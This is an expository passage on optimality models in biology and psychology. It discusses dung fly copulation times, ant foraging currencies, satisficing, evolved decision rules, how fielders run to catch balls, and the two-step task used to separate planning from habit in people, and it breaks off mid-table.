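Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue of the journal that modellers had a much more sophisticated view of constraints than this, though they agreed with some of the complaints about foraging studies. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had already given a more basic reply in 1978. He conceded that biologists have to assume optimality, and said that what they test is whether a behaviour serves a specific function. Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary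 biology*, likewise say that the models are for understanding adaptations, not for showing that selection produces the best possible animals. David Stephens and John Krebs took a similar view in their 1986 book on foraging. The logic is

optimality + options + currency + constraints → prediction

If the prediction fails, at least one item on the left is wrong. Modellers keep the first, the general assumption, and look for the mistake among the other three. Pierce and Ollason reply that there can then be no evidence for optimal foraging. They are right about the general assumption, but researchers can still learn which currency or constraint is wrong. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues that optimality models will remain useful whether or not adaptationism is correct. Adaptationism is roughly the view that selection is by far the most important influence on how traits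 evolve.

The starlings' choices between fixed and variable delays show how a currency can fail, since they counted against four of the five proposed explanations. But a rough match to one of five predictions is weak evidence, because any indifference point between 4.8 and 31.5 seconds would have been within 5.4 seconds of at least one of them. The more currencies researchers try, the closer a match must be to be convincing.

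### How long a dung fly should copulate

Male yellow dung flies gather around fresh cowpats, where females come to lay their eggs. After mating, the male stays on the female's back and guards her while she lays, because a rival that mates with her will displace much of his sperm. The longer he copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but the less time he has to find another female.

The zoologist Geoff Parker measured these gains by irradiating some males, so that the eggs they fertilized didn't hatch. Experiments with interrupted matings showed that a male's share of the eggs rises quickly at first and then levels off. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, reports that the last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the remaining eggs on average.

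If P(t) is the share of eggs a male fertilizes by copulating for t minutes, and T is the time he needs to find a female and guard her, he should choose t to maximize

P(t) / (t + T)

Ecologists call this approach the marginal value theorem, and it also applies to great tits leaving a patch. The male should stop when staying longer would gain him eggs more slowly than his average rate over the whole cycle. Suppose T is 150 minutes and P(t) = 1 − exp(−0.06t).

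| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilized | Share of a clutch gained per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 24.7% |
| 36 | 88% | 28.5% |
| 42 | 92% | 28.7% |
| 60 | 97% | 27.8% |

With these round numbers, the best time is 42 minutes. Parker and R. A. Stuart published a model of this kind in 1976. Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020) report in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* that the 1976 model also predicts 42 minutes for real flies, compared with an observed average of about 36.

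The six-minute gap may not matter much to a fly. In the example, a male that stops at 36 minutes gains only 0.7% less than one that stops at 42, so selection would act weakly against him. The gap would disappear if T were 92 minutes instead of 150, because the best time would then be 36. A modeller who did not know how long males spend searching could therefore pick whichever value of T fitted best. Parker had less freedom to choose T because he could estimate searching and guarding times from field data.

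The model was further off for the smallest males, which stopped copulating considerably sooner than it predicted. Small males do copulate for longer than large ones, as they should, because they transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and guard a female. The model assumed that a male's sperm went directly into the female's storage organs and pushed out an equal amount of his rivals' sperm. Separate studies using tissue sections and isotope labels found that the sperm first enters another chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts then carry it into storage. A simulation that included this step and used measured values predicted times close to those observed for males of all natural sizes.

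This constraint has much better support than Cowie's travel cost, because a researcher can find sperm in the first chamber without knowing how long flies copulate. The revised model also matched how much longer males copulate with larger females, and it predicted that a male who takes over a female partway through laying should copulate for longer if she has more eggs left. Males do this, though the predicted increase was slightly too steep. Cowie's travel cost might have been a discovery too, if he had measured it and found the value his model needed.

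Optimality models can also compete with each other. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a model in which males do as well as possible over a whole day while their sperm reserves change. The model predicts that larger males copulate for longer, but the studies that Simmons and colleagues review found the opposite. This is evidence against the model, but not against optimality in general.

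### Putting adaptationism to the test

In *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) wanted to test the general claim as well. For each trait, biologists would build a model that includes selection but leaves out other evolutionary influences, then check whether it predicts the trait's actual values, not just the direction in which they change. If such models succeeded for most traits, adaptationism would be correct.

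By this standard, the dung fly's copulation time looks more like a near miss than a success, although Parker describes it as in the general area of the prediction. Whether researchers reject the model would also depend on the sample size. If copulation times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a six-minute gap is only 1.3 standard errors with 5 flies, and a researcher would probably report that the model fits. With 50 flies, the gap is 4.2 standard errors, and the researcher would reject the model. Pierce and Ollason had already complained that poor data are more likely to support a model, so researchers should report how large a gap their test of fit could have detected.

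Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that a good fit would not be enough to establish adaptationism. A model takes some constraints as given, and these may explain much of the result. The female fly's anatomy, for example, affects how quickly a male's sperm reaches storage, and selection on males acts within that limit. A model without selection might also fit equally well. Comparing rival models is therefore more informative than checking whether one of them fits. A model in which every male copulates for 36 minutes would match the average perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why small males take longer than large ones.

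### Settling for good enough

Animals that miss the optimum may be satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. In 1992, David Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory. He argued that it was often a simpler explanation, and that an animal short of time or information might have to use a rule of thumb.

Ward cited an experiment on the ant *Lasius pallitarsis*. Colonies that ate full-strength liquid food did not grow significantly more than colonies that ate half-strength food, so he argued that ants could satisfice by treating the two alike. Nonacs and Dill, who had run the experiment, replied in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* (1993) that colonies consistently preferred the stronger food when both were equally safe. Even a gain in growth too small for the experiment to detect would have made this preference worthwhile.

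Nonacs and Dill had also made the richer food more dangerous to collect, so that three currencies predicted different choices.

| What the colony maximizes | Predicted choice |
|---|---|
| Energy | Always prefer the rich, dangerous patch |
| Survival of workers | Always prefer the poor, safe patch |
| Colony growth | Prefer the rich patch if the extra growth outweighs the deaths |

The ants' choices fitted the third. The difference in expected growth explained 82% of the variation in how much they used the dangerous patch, while the difference in energy did not significantly predict it. Colonies used the two patches equally when the extra growth roughly made up for the weight of the lost workers.

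Nonacs and Dill also argue that satisficing is untestable, because every living animal has done well enough to stay alive. This is a fair criticism of the vague version of satisficing, but Ward's claim about the ants led to a prediction that proved wrong. Nonacs and Dill add that if an animal has to decide within a second, a quick and fairly accurate rule of thumb is the optimal choice. This defence makes optimality harder to test, since a modeller who can add any limits can make any rule optimal. As with the dung flies, researchers have to measure the limits separately.

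Ward's other example was a study in which only 63% of Columbian ground squirrels foraged as an optimality model predicted. But the other 37% had lower reproductive success, which supports the model's currency regardless of how many squirrels fitted its predictions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a sick squirrel might both forage and breed poorly. In *Why we need ecology and evolution*, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues ask for the same kind of evidence before anyone calls unexpected behaviour maladaptive.

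### Which rules selection favours

Selection can change behaviour only by changing whatever produces it. Behavioural ecologists have often set those underlying causes aside by making two assumptions. The phenotypic gambit is the assumption that genetics does not limit which traits can evolve. The behavioural gambit, named by Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, is the assumption that learning and other psychological processes do not limit adaptive behaviour. The first assumption fails when a host accepts cuckoo eggs because a mutation for rejecting them hasn't appeared yet, which is one form of evolutionary lag. An exception to the second is the catbird that apparently learned to recognize plaster eggs as its own, then threw out a real one.

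Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau therefore recommend studying how selection acts on the processes themselves. Fawcett, Marshall and Higginson (2015), in *The Evolution of Mechanisms Underlying Behaviour*, describe a model that compared an evolved foraging rule, which used metabolic energy, with the best possible strategy. The rule was less accurate but generalized across similar conditions. This was a major advantage in complex environments, where animals can meet situations their ancestors never did.

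John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and others at Bristol ask which rules selection would favour in a world that changes. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues show in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that a rule favoured in this way can make animals look too optimistic. Suppose an animal must survive 30 days to breed and can't tell how many predators are around. Half of seasons are dangerous and half are safe. A bold animal feeds more than a cautious one, which helps it in a safe season and harms it in a dangerous one.

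| | Cautious animal | Bold animal |
|---|---|---|
| Daily survival when dangerous | 80% | 70% |
| Daily survival when safe | 98% | 99% |
| Average daily survival | 89% | 84.5% |
| Survival to day 30, if danger lasts all season or not at all | 27% | 37% |
| Survival to day 30, if danger changes at random each day | 3% | 0.6% |

Hardly any animal survives a dangerous season whatever it does, so selection favours boldness, which works best in safe seasons. If an experimenter made the danger change at random every day, the animals would seem to underestimate the danger.

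The same approach may explain state-dependent valuation. The best food may differ between rich and poor periods, and an animal that can't tell directly which period it is in can use hunger as a clue that times are poor. Choosing well matters most in poor periods, so selection should favour learning more strongly from food eaten when hungry.

Researchers who work this way start with a puzzling behaviour and make the model's environment more complicated until it predicts the behaviour. Gould and Lewontin criticised something close to this. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues accept that finding one adaptive explanation doesn't rule out others, and say that models should also predict where a bias will be strongest. Honeybees that expect 50% sugar are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only known 20%, and such contrast effects should be stronger in species whose food supply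 fluctuates more. Experimenters have found them in starlings and various mammals but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons, though ancestry could explain this pattern as well as ecology could. A more direct test would expose groups of animals to different patterns of change, or let fruit flies evolve under them.

### The process behind a good fit

A male dung fly could come close to the best copulation time by stopping after he has transferred a fixed amount of sperm, without comparing one female with the next. Males of different sizes transfer roughly the same total amount. If a large male transfers 1.2 units per minute, a small one transfers 0.8, and both stop after 36 units, the large male will take 30 minutes and the small one 45. The rule therefore makes small males copulate for longer, as the optimality model predicts. To adjust to the number of eggs left after a takeover, a male would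 need only one more cue, and Simmons and colleagues suggest that he may use the swelling of the female's abdomen.

An optimizer should also respond to how hard it is to find another female. In the earlier example, doubling T to 300 minutes raises the best copulation time from 42 to 52 minutes, but a male that stopped after a fixed amount would copulate for the same time as before. In experiments, males copulated 10% longer when no dung was present, perhaps because finding a female takes longer away from dung. This counts against the simplest fixed-amount rule, but a male could follow the rule "stay longer if you can't smell dung" without estimating how long his next search will take.

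Mate choice raises the same problem. Castellano (2015), in *Bayes’ rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, models a female who takes several imprecise looks at a male to decide whether he is better than average. An ideal female would use Bayes' theorem to update the probability after each look. Castellano shows that when her judgements are imprecise, a simple running total gives nearly the same result:

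new total = old total + δ × (perceived quality − average quality)

Here δ is larger when the female can judge males more accurately. She accepts a male if the total rises above one threshold and rejects him if it falls below another. A female who calculated the probabilities would choose nearly the same mates, so a good fit would support a claim about what the behaviour is for, but not about the process that produces it.

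## Fielders running to catch a ball

As with mate choice, people running to catch a high ball could be making calculations or following a simple rule that gives nearly the same result. But experimenters can change the ball's flight while someone is running.

Two main accounts describe how a fielder, such as a baseball outfielder, reaches the ball. In the first, the fielder predicts where the ball will land and runs there. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces one version to Saxberg, who suggested that fielders see the ball's initial speed and direction and feed them into an internal simulation of its flight. In the second, the fielder runs so that some visual quantity stays steady, and this leads them to the right place without their knowing where the ball will land.

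### Why a steady rise leads to the ball

Seville Chapman worked out the best-known rule of the second kind in 1968. Suppose a ball starts and lands at eye height and there is no air resistance. If it flies for T seconds, its height after t seconds is

h = (g/2) × t × (T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, it still has v × (T − t) to travel. Someone standing at the landing point sees the ball at an angle α above the horizontal, where

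tan α = height / distance = gt / (2v)

The T − t cancels, so tan α rises at a constant rate. The table shows tan α for a ball that travels 80 metres in 4 seconds, with g rounded to 10.

| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at the landing point | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stands 10 m too far back | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stands 10 m too far forward | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
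| Starts 10 m too far back, runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

If the rise in tan α is slowing down, the ball will land in front of the fielder, who should run forward. If the rise is speeding up, the ball will go overhead, and the fielder should run back. Psychologists call this rule optical acceleration cancellation.

The rule works because a fielder who keeps tan α equal to ct, where c is any constant, is always at a horizontal distance of h/(ct) from the ball. When the ball comes down, h is zero, so the distance is zero. This is true whatever the shape of the flight. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) proves that the rule still leads to the ball when there is air resistance, provided the fielder can run fast enough to follow it. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its distance or the strength of gravity.

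If the ball is also heading to one side, Chapman's fielder keeps its bearing constant, which means that the compass direction from fielder to ball doesn't change. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different rule in 1995, the linear optical trajectory. Let β be the horizontal angle, as the fielder sees it, between the ball and the place where it was hit. The fielder runs so that

tan α / tan β = constant

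The ball's image then moves in a straight line up and away from the batter. For example, if tan α doubles, tan β has to double too. This rule ties sideways running to forward and backward running, whereas Chapman's fielder controls them separately.

### What running paths show

In 1996, McLeod and Dienes studied people running to catch real cricket balls and found that tan α, where α is the angle of the fielder's gaze above the horizontal, rose at a nearly constant rate. The fielders also ran to the same place in different ways depending on the ball's flight. This is evidence that fielders don't sprint to the landing point and wait.

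However, prediction could also produce these paths. The fielder in the last row of the table could have predicted the landing point perfectly and chosen a speed that would bring him there just in time. He would see the same steady rise as someone who followed Chapman's rule. To find out whether the rise controls the running, an experimenter has to disturb the rise, which is impossible with an ordinary ball.

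McLeod, Reed and colleagues, in *How soccer players head the ball*, used virtual reality to test whether players predict where the ball will land or rely on their angle of gaze. Two experienced amateur players each tried to head 480 balls. Half the balls left their normal curve in mid-flight and continued in a straight line, at a speed that brought them to the same place at the same time as the curve would have. A player who had already predicted the landing point could have carried on as before. But the change stopped the angle of gaze from rising, so a player who relied on that angle should have run forward.

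Both players accelerated forwards about 300 milliseconds after the change, even if they had been running backwards. They ended up an average of 14.5 cm further forward. One player's success rate at heading the ball fell from 75% to 66%, and the other's fell from 74% to 57%.

In a second experiment, with four players, the ball went to one side and suddenly sped up or slowed down. The players only needed to run sideways, but they also moved back when the ball sped up and forward when it slowed down. They seemed to be trying to restore the rate at which the angle had been changing before the ball changed speed. McLeod and colleagues concluded that the players remembered how the angle had been changing and expected it to continue smoothly. The linear optical trajectory rule fit the players' paths poorly, since only 3 of the 12 average paths (four players running to three places) produced a straight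 image.

### The test at Brown University

Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren published a test of all three explanations in 2009. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), their participants were eight men and four women, all experienced ball players. The volunteers ran after computer-generated balls (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010). The researchers changed the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight in ways impossible for a real ball.

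| Explanation | Predicted response to the change |
|---|---|
| Early prediction of the landing point | Keep running to the same place |
| Linear optical trajectory | Change forward or backward running and sideways running together |
| Optical acceleration cancellation with a constant bearing | Change forward or backward running only |

The results matched the last row. Science 2.0's *How do outfielders catch fly balls* reports that the players adjusted their forward and backward running to the ball's angle of elevation, and separately ran sideways to keep its bearing constant. The researchers concluded that fielders can catch a ball "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". Warren went further in a Brown University (2010) press release and said the finding contradicted popular theories that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

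The first conclusion is much easier to defend than the second. The experiment is strong evidence that fielders don't make one early prediction of where the ball will land and stick to it. But they might keep updating their prediction as they watch the ball, in which case they would also respond to a change in its flight.

The change in the soccer experiment shows why. Suppose a ball is 5 metres up, at the top of its flight, with one second left before it lands. The experimenter makes it fall in a straight line at a steady 5 metres per second, so it still lands on time. A fielder who sees this downward speed and expects gravity to increase it will predict a landing after about 0.62 seconds. If the ball is moving forward at 8 metres per second, the predicted landing point is 3 metres short of the real one. The fielder should therefore run forward, as the soccer players did, even though this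 fielder relies entirely on an internal model.

### An optimizer that seems to follow the rules

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a fielder that keeps predicting. It has a blurred view of the ball, which gets worse when it looks away, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. It also has an internal model of how the ball flies. At each moment, it looks for the sequence of movements that minimizes

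(predicted miss)² + uncertainty about the ball + effort

with a weight on each part. It makes the first movement in the sequence, looks again and makes a new plan. The simulated fielder is therefore an internal optimizer.

The researchers first gave the simulated fielder a ball that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from where the fielder started, as in an earlier experiment with people. The simulated fielder ran along a curve, as people do. The tangent of its angle of gaze rose steadily, and the ball's bearing stayed within about 5 degrees. Its runs also fitted the linear optical trajectory and a rule that combines Chapman's with tracking the ball. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) point out in *Computational elements of natural vision* that the simulated fielder doesn't measure or represent any of the angles in these rules. So a fielder's path can fit a rule closely even if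 the fielder isn't using it.

The simulated fielder breaks the rules when it can't reach the ball while watching it. Suppose the ball will land 15 metres behind a fielder in 3 seconds. If the fielder ran backwards at 4 metres per second, it would cover only 12 metres. If it turned away from the ball and ran forwards at 7 metres per second, it would get there in just over 2 seconds. Belousov and colleagues' fielder does this, then turns back to the ball when it is close enough.

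How often the fielder looks back depends on how predictable the ball is and on the fielder's reaction time. The researchers varied both for a ball that landed about 14 metres away after 3 seconds.

| | Predictable ball | Unpredictable ball |
|---|---|---|
| Short reaction time | Turns to the ball as soon as it can, then keeps watching | Switches several times between looking and running |
| Long reaction time | Runs to the predicted point without watching | Misses if both problems are bad enough |

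An outfielder with 3 seconds to catch a ball can mostly ignore a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, but that delay matters to a baseball catcher, who crouches behind the batter and has only a fraction of a second to catch a pitch.

Simulations by Belousov and colleagues show that people's normal runs are close to what an optimizer would do. The researchers say these results explain human catching, but simulations can't show that people optimize, since another mechanism could produce the same policy. Höfer and colleagues let a learning program adjust a controller that turned camera input directly into movement, and the program arrived at a policy equivalent to Chapman's rule. The optimization took place during learning, and the finished controller only had to react. A person could have learned the rule through practice in much the same way.

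Höfer and colleagues also found that controllers that predicted the landing point coped better with random noise, while Chapman's rule coped better with a steady influence that the predictor's model left out, such as air resistance. This suggests an experiment in which people chase virtual balls with unfamiliar amounts of drag. A fielder who relies on a model without the extra drag should at first run too far back, while a fielder who follows Chapman's rule should not.

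### Changing gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested continuous prediction by changing gravity. They argue that their model and the optical rule make almost the same predictions for the conditions Fink's team used. Their simulated fielder estimates how long the ball will stay in the air. At the start of the flight, the estimate is

time left = 2 × s × ω / (g × θ)

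where s is the ball's real diameter, θ is the angle it takes up in the fielder's view, and ω is how fast the angle of gaze is rising. Dividing s by θ gives the ball's distance, and multiplying by ω gives its upward speed. Dividing that by g gives the time to the top of the flight, and doubling it allows for the way down. The fielder uses the result to estimate the landing point, then updates both estimates while running.

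Suppose a ball 40 metres away will reach the fielder in 3.5 seconds. If an experimenter makes gravity 10% stronger but keeps the flight time the same, the ball must start with 10% more upward speed. A fielder who assumes normal gravity will then expect it to stay up for 3.85 seconds and land about 4 metres farther back than it does. A fielder using the optical rule should instead correct more strongly both when running forward and when running back, because stronger gravity makes every value of tan α and its acceleration 10% larger.

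The researchers tested 12 people in virtual reality and analysed data from 11. Each person chased 900 virtual soccer balls, which landed 3 metres away in various directions. Gravity and ball size were normal, 10% below normal or 10% above. Gravity affected the paths (p < 0.001). When it was stronger, people's paths shifted away from the oncoming ball, whether it landed in front of them or behind. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but the optical rule did not, even when the researchers gave it extra adjustable parameters.

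The best-fitting model was of a fielder who gave 19% weight to normal gravity and 81% to the simulated gravity. Ball size had little effect on the paths (p = 0.08), so people either judged the size correctly or didn't use it much. Ball size did affect their estimates of when the ball would land, which they made after it had disappeared.

This is the best evidence here that fielders use more than Chapman's rule, but it has weaknesses. The ball disappeared for the last 10% of each flight, and people had to head for where they thought it would land, which might have encouraged them to predict. The researchers also tested only one version of the optical rule. A fielder who remembered how quickly the angle normally rises, as McLeod's soccer players seemed to, might also react to unusual gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner acknowledge that people could detect the change in gravity from a combination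 of visual cues, without representing gravity internally.

A fielder who predicts the landing point isn't necessarily an internal optimizer. The fielder could run there without comparing options, like a starling that always flies back to its old winter quarters.

### Balls that go overhead

Harder catches are more useful for testing whether fielders compare options. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer point out that fielders who follow the optical rules miss some balls they could catch by running at full speed to the landing point. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long ball, ran towards the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown Alumni Magazine presents this catch as an example of optical acceleration cancellation, but a fielder can't respond to the ball's angle while not looking at it.

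Fielders also have to decide whether a ball is worth chasing. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether optical acceleration cancellation could explain these judgements if it took account of how fast a fielder can run and accelerate. They concluded that people do not base the judgements on this rule. People could still be using another simple cue.

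Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing fielders with balls that fly over their heads. The optimal-control model predicts that they will switch between looking where they are running and looking at the ball, while the optical rules require them to keep watching it. But a longer rule could produce the switching too: "If the ball is getting away from you, turn and run, then look back." To distinguish a fielder who follows this rule from an optimizer, an experimenter could tell fielders before launching a virtual ball that it will swerve unpredictably. An optimizer should look back more often on the first ball, even before it swerves, while a fielder who follows the longer rule should look back as often as usual.

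## The two-step task and the search for planning in people

A fielder who hears that a ball will swerve can adjust before seeing it swerve. Psychologists have tested rats for a similar kind of foresight since 1981, when Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used outcome revaluation on rats that pressed a lever for food.

### Rats and spoiled pellets

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The rat is then returned to its home cage, which has no lever, and the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat as many as it wants or by making it feel sick after eating them. When the rat goes back to the lever, pressing it no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn from new pellets.

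A model-free rat stores a value for pressing the lever and updates it after each press:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the value. The rat never pressed the lever while it was losing interest in the pellets, so the stored value is still high and the rat should keep pressing. A model-based rat knows that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants them, so it should press less. Psychologists call the first behaviour habitual and the second goal-directed.

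A rat that has been sick might also press less because it is less active. Experimenters can control for this by using two levers that deliver different flavours and spoiling only one flavour. A general loss of energy should reduce pressing on both levers equally.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, but after much longer training they keep pressing. The same action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit.

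De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same change in people in five new experiments, but none succeeded. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had succeeded with 31 people.

| What people did | Number of people | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
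| Pressed keys to win imaginary coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days |

In the first experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist after training. People's responses to the signal for that shock fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the shock that still seemed possible, and extra training made no significant difference. In the fourth experiment, people ate one snack until they wanted no more. Those who had trained for three days had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for those who had trained for one day, but they were just as sensitive to no longer wanting the snack.

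The evidence that practice has no effect is only moderate. In the coin and corn-chip experiments, the data were about four times as probable if practice had no effect as if it had one, and the noise experiment was inconclusive. Thousands of key presses may also be too little practice to override a clear instruction about what is now worth having.

Goal-directed actions can also look like habits if the experimenter doesn't reduce the outcome's value enough, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. For example, someone who is full of popcorn but would like some later has a good reason to keep pressing for it. An alternative test changes the action's effect so that pressing prevents the reward, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test also fails to detect habit induction in humans.

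### Two choices and a coin

A revaluation experiment gives only a few informative choices per subject, because the subject soon learns from the new situation. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that changes the value of outcomes on every trial. Seventeen people each did 201 trials in a brain scanner.

On each trial, a person first chose between two Tibetan characters, which we can call A and B. The choice led to one of two coloured screens, say pink or blue, each with two more characters to choose from. The second choice won either a coin or nothing. A led to the pink screen 70% of the time and the blue one 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Researchers call the 70% transitions common and the 30% ones rare.

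These percentages stayed fixed, but each second-stage character had its own chance of paying out, which drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. People therefore had to keep learning which characters were most likely to pay out. They knew beforehand that each first choice led mainly to one screen, but they had to find out which screen.

Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition, and wins a coin. A model-free learner raises its stored value for A because that choice ended in a coin. If A and B both started at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, A's value rises to 0.75 and B's stays at 0.5, so the learner should choose A again.

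A model-based learner credits the character on the blue screen instead. Suppose the better character on each screen was worth 0.5 and the other 0.25, and the coin raises the one on the blue screen to 0.75. The learner then works out

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

This learner should switch to B, because B is the better way to get back to the blue screen.

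The same calculation works for the other three possible outcomes of a trial. Suppose a learner turns values into choices by repeating A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (value of A − value of B))). The last column mixes the two sets of values, with 39% of the weight on the model-based ones.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner repeats A | Model-based learner repeats A | Mixture repeats A |
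|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Rare transition, coin | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| Common transition, no coin | 22% | 38% | 28% |
| Rare transition, no coin | 22% | 62% | 36% |

Only the coin affects whether the model-free learner repeats its choice. For the model-based learner, the coin's effect reverses after a rare transition, which statisticians call an interaction between reward and transition. The mixture shows both patterns. A coin makes it more likely to repeat its choice after either transition, by 44 percentage points after a common one but only 28 after a rare one.

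Daw and colleagues found both signatures in people's choices. The effect of reward was highly significant (p < 0.00000001), and so was the interaction (p < 0.00005). They then fitted a model in which

value of a choice = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a purely model-free learner. The median across the 17 people was 0.39, but individuals varied a lot, and only 10 had a positive estimate for the interaction.

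The brain scans complicated the idea that people have two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists associate with model-free learning, also reflected model-based values. This effect was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner might train a model-free system, which could later produce the planner's choices without new planning.

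### Planning for 80 pence

A person who understands the task may still have little reason to plan. Suppose the best character on the pink screen pays out 60% of the time and the best on the blue screen 50%. Someone who always chooses A wins on 57% of trials, and someone who picks A or B at random wins on 55%. Over 201 trials, the difference is four coins. Daw and colleagues paid 20 pence per coin, so planning the first choice perfectly would earn an extra 80 pence.

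A real planner would earn even less, because it has to discover which screen is better while the chances of reward drift. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated learners on the original task, with each one's settings chosen to maximize its reward. The model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the model-based one on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than a learner that chose at random between A and B and learned only about the second-stage characters. In simulations for *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Wouter Kool and colleagues also found that planning didn't improve performance.

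A low w therefore doesn't show that people can't plan. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found that people's hand movements could reveal that they knew a task's structure even when they didn't use it to choose. Similarly, the starlings pecked at the right times for both delays but didn't use that knowledge in their choices.

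Later versions of the task made planning more worthwhile. In one, each trial begins at one of two starting points. Both lead to the same two second-stage states, and each first choice always leads to the same state. If a state starts giving larger rewards, a planner that discovers this from one starting point can use it from the other straight away, while a learner that stores a separate value for each first choice has to learn it separately from each starting point. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) used a task of this kind and found that people relied more on planning where it brought them larger rewards.

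### Habits that look like planning

The standard model-free learner treats every first choice as the same situation. Akam and colleagues asked what would happen if it also remembered how the last trial ended. Such a learner could discover four rules by ordinary trial and error:

- After a coin on the pink screen, choose A.
- After a coin on the blue screen, choose B.
- After no coin on the pink screen, choose B.
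- After no coin on the blue screen, choose A.

If this learner chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition and wins, it switches to B, as the planner does. It shows the same interaction as the planner in all four cases, although it never predicts where A or B will lead. Once it has learned these rules, it follows a rule of thumb that uses the last result as its cue.

An experimenter can detect this learner because it ignores everything before the last trial, while a planner's values build up over many trials. Akam and colleagues therefore also simulated a more sophisticated learner, which uses many past results to infer which screen is currently better. They tested it on a simplified task in which one screen gave a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped every 50 trials. If this learner starts with even odds and gets a coin on the blue screen, it puts the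 chance that blue is the better screen at 80%. A second coin there raises this to about 94%. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing B if blue is better.

This learner makes inferences, but it doesn't work out the consequences of choosing A or B. On the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and this learner won about as often, while the standard model-free learner won on 59.4%. Its choices also looked very similar to the planner's. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the data, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while a person usually does about 200 trials.

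They doubt that such rules explain most of the results from people, who know the task's structure in advance and have little time to discover the rules. The explanation is more plausible for laboratory animals, which often train for thousands of trials, and it might also apply to people after long practice. A demanding second task normally makes people's choices less model-based, but this effect disappears after enough training on the two-step task. By then, people may have replaced planning with a fixed response to whichever screen is currently giving rewards.

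Another problem with the simplified task is that even the standard model-free learner shows the interaction. Suppose pink is the good screen. When the learner chooses A, 80% of trials end in either a common transition with a coin or a rare transition without one. When it chooses B, only 20% do. A learner that chose A probably already valued it more highly, so it will probably choose A again whatever the last result was. This would look like planning in an analysis of only the last trial.

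Akam and colleagues showed that researchers can remove the false signal by including in the analysis whether the first choice was the better one. The problem is tiny in the original task, because both the transitions and the coins are much less predictable. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also shows that small changes to the task can make purely model-free learners produce the interaction.

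### Planners with the wrong idea

The opposite mistake is also possible. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare set out to study how people form habits, and found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect that neither kind of learning could explain. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they concluded that people had misunderstood the task. They replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained why each event happened, including the rare transitions. To their surprise, the evidence for model-free learning disappeared.

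One story involved a magic carpet and the other a spaceship. The probabilities were the same as in the original task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) compared the model-based weights with those from two earlier experiments.

| Version of the task | Median w |
|---|---|
| Original, 17 people | 0.39 |
| Repeat by Kool and colleagues, 206 people | 0.27 |
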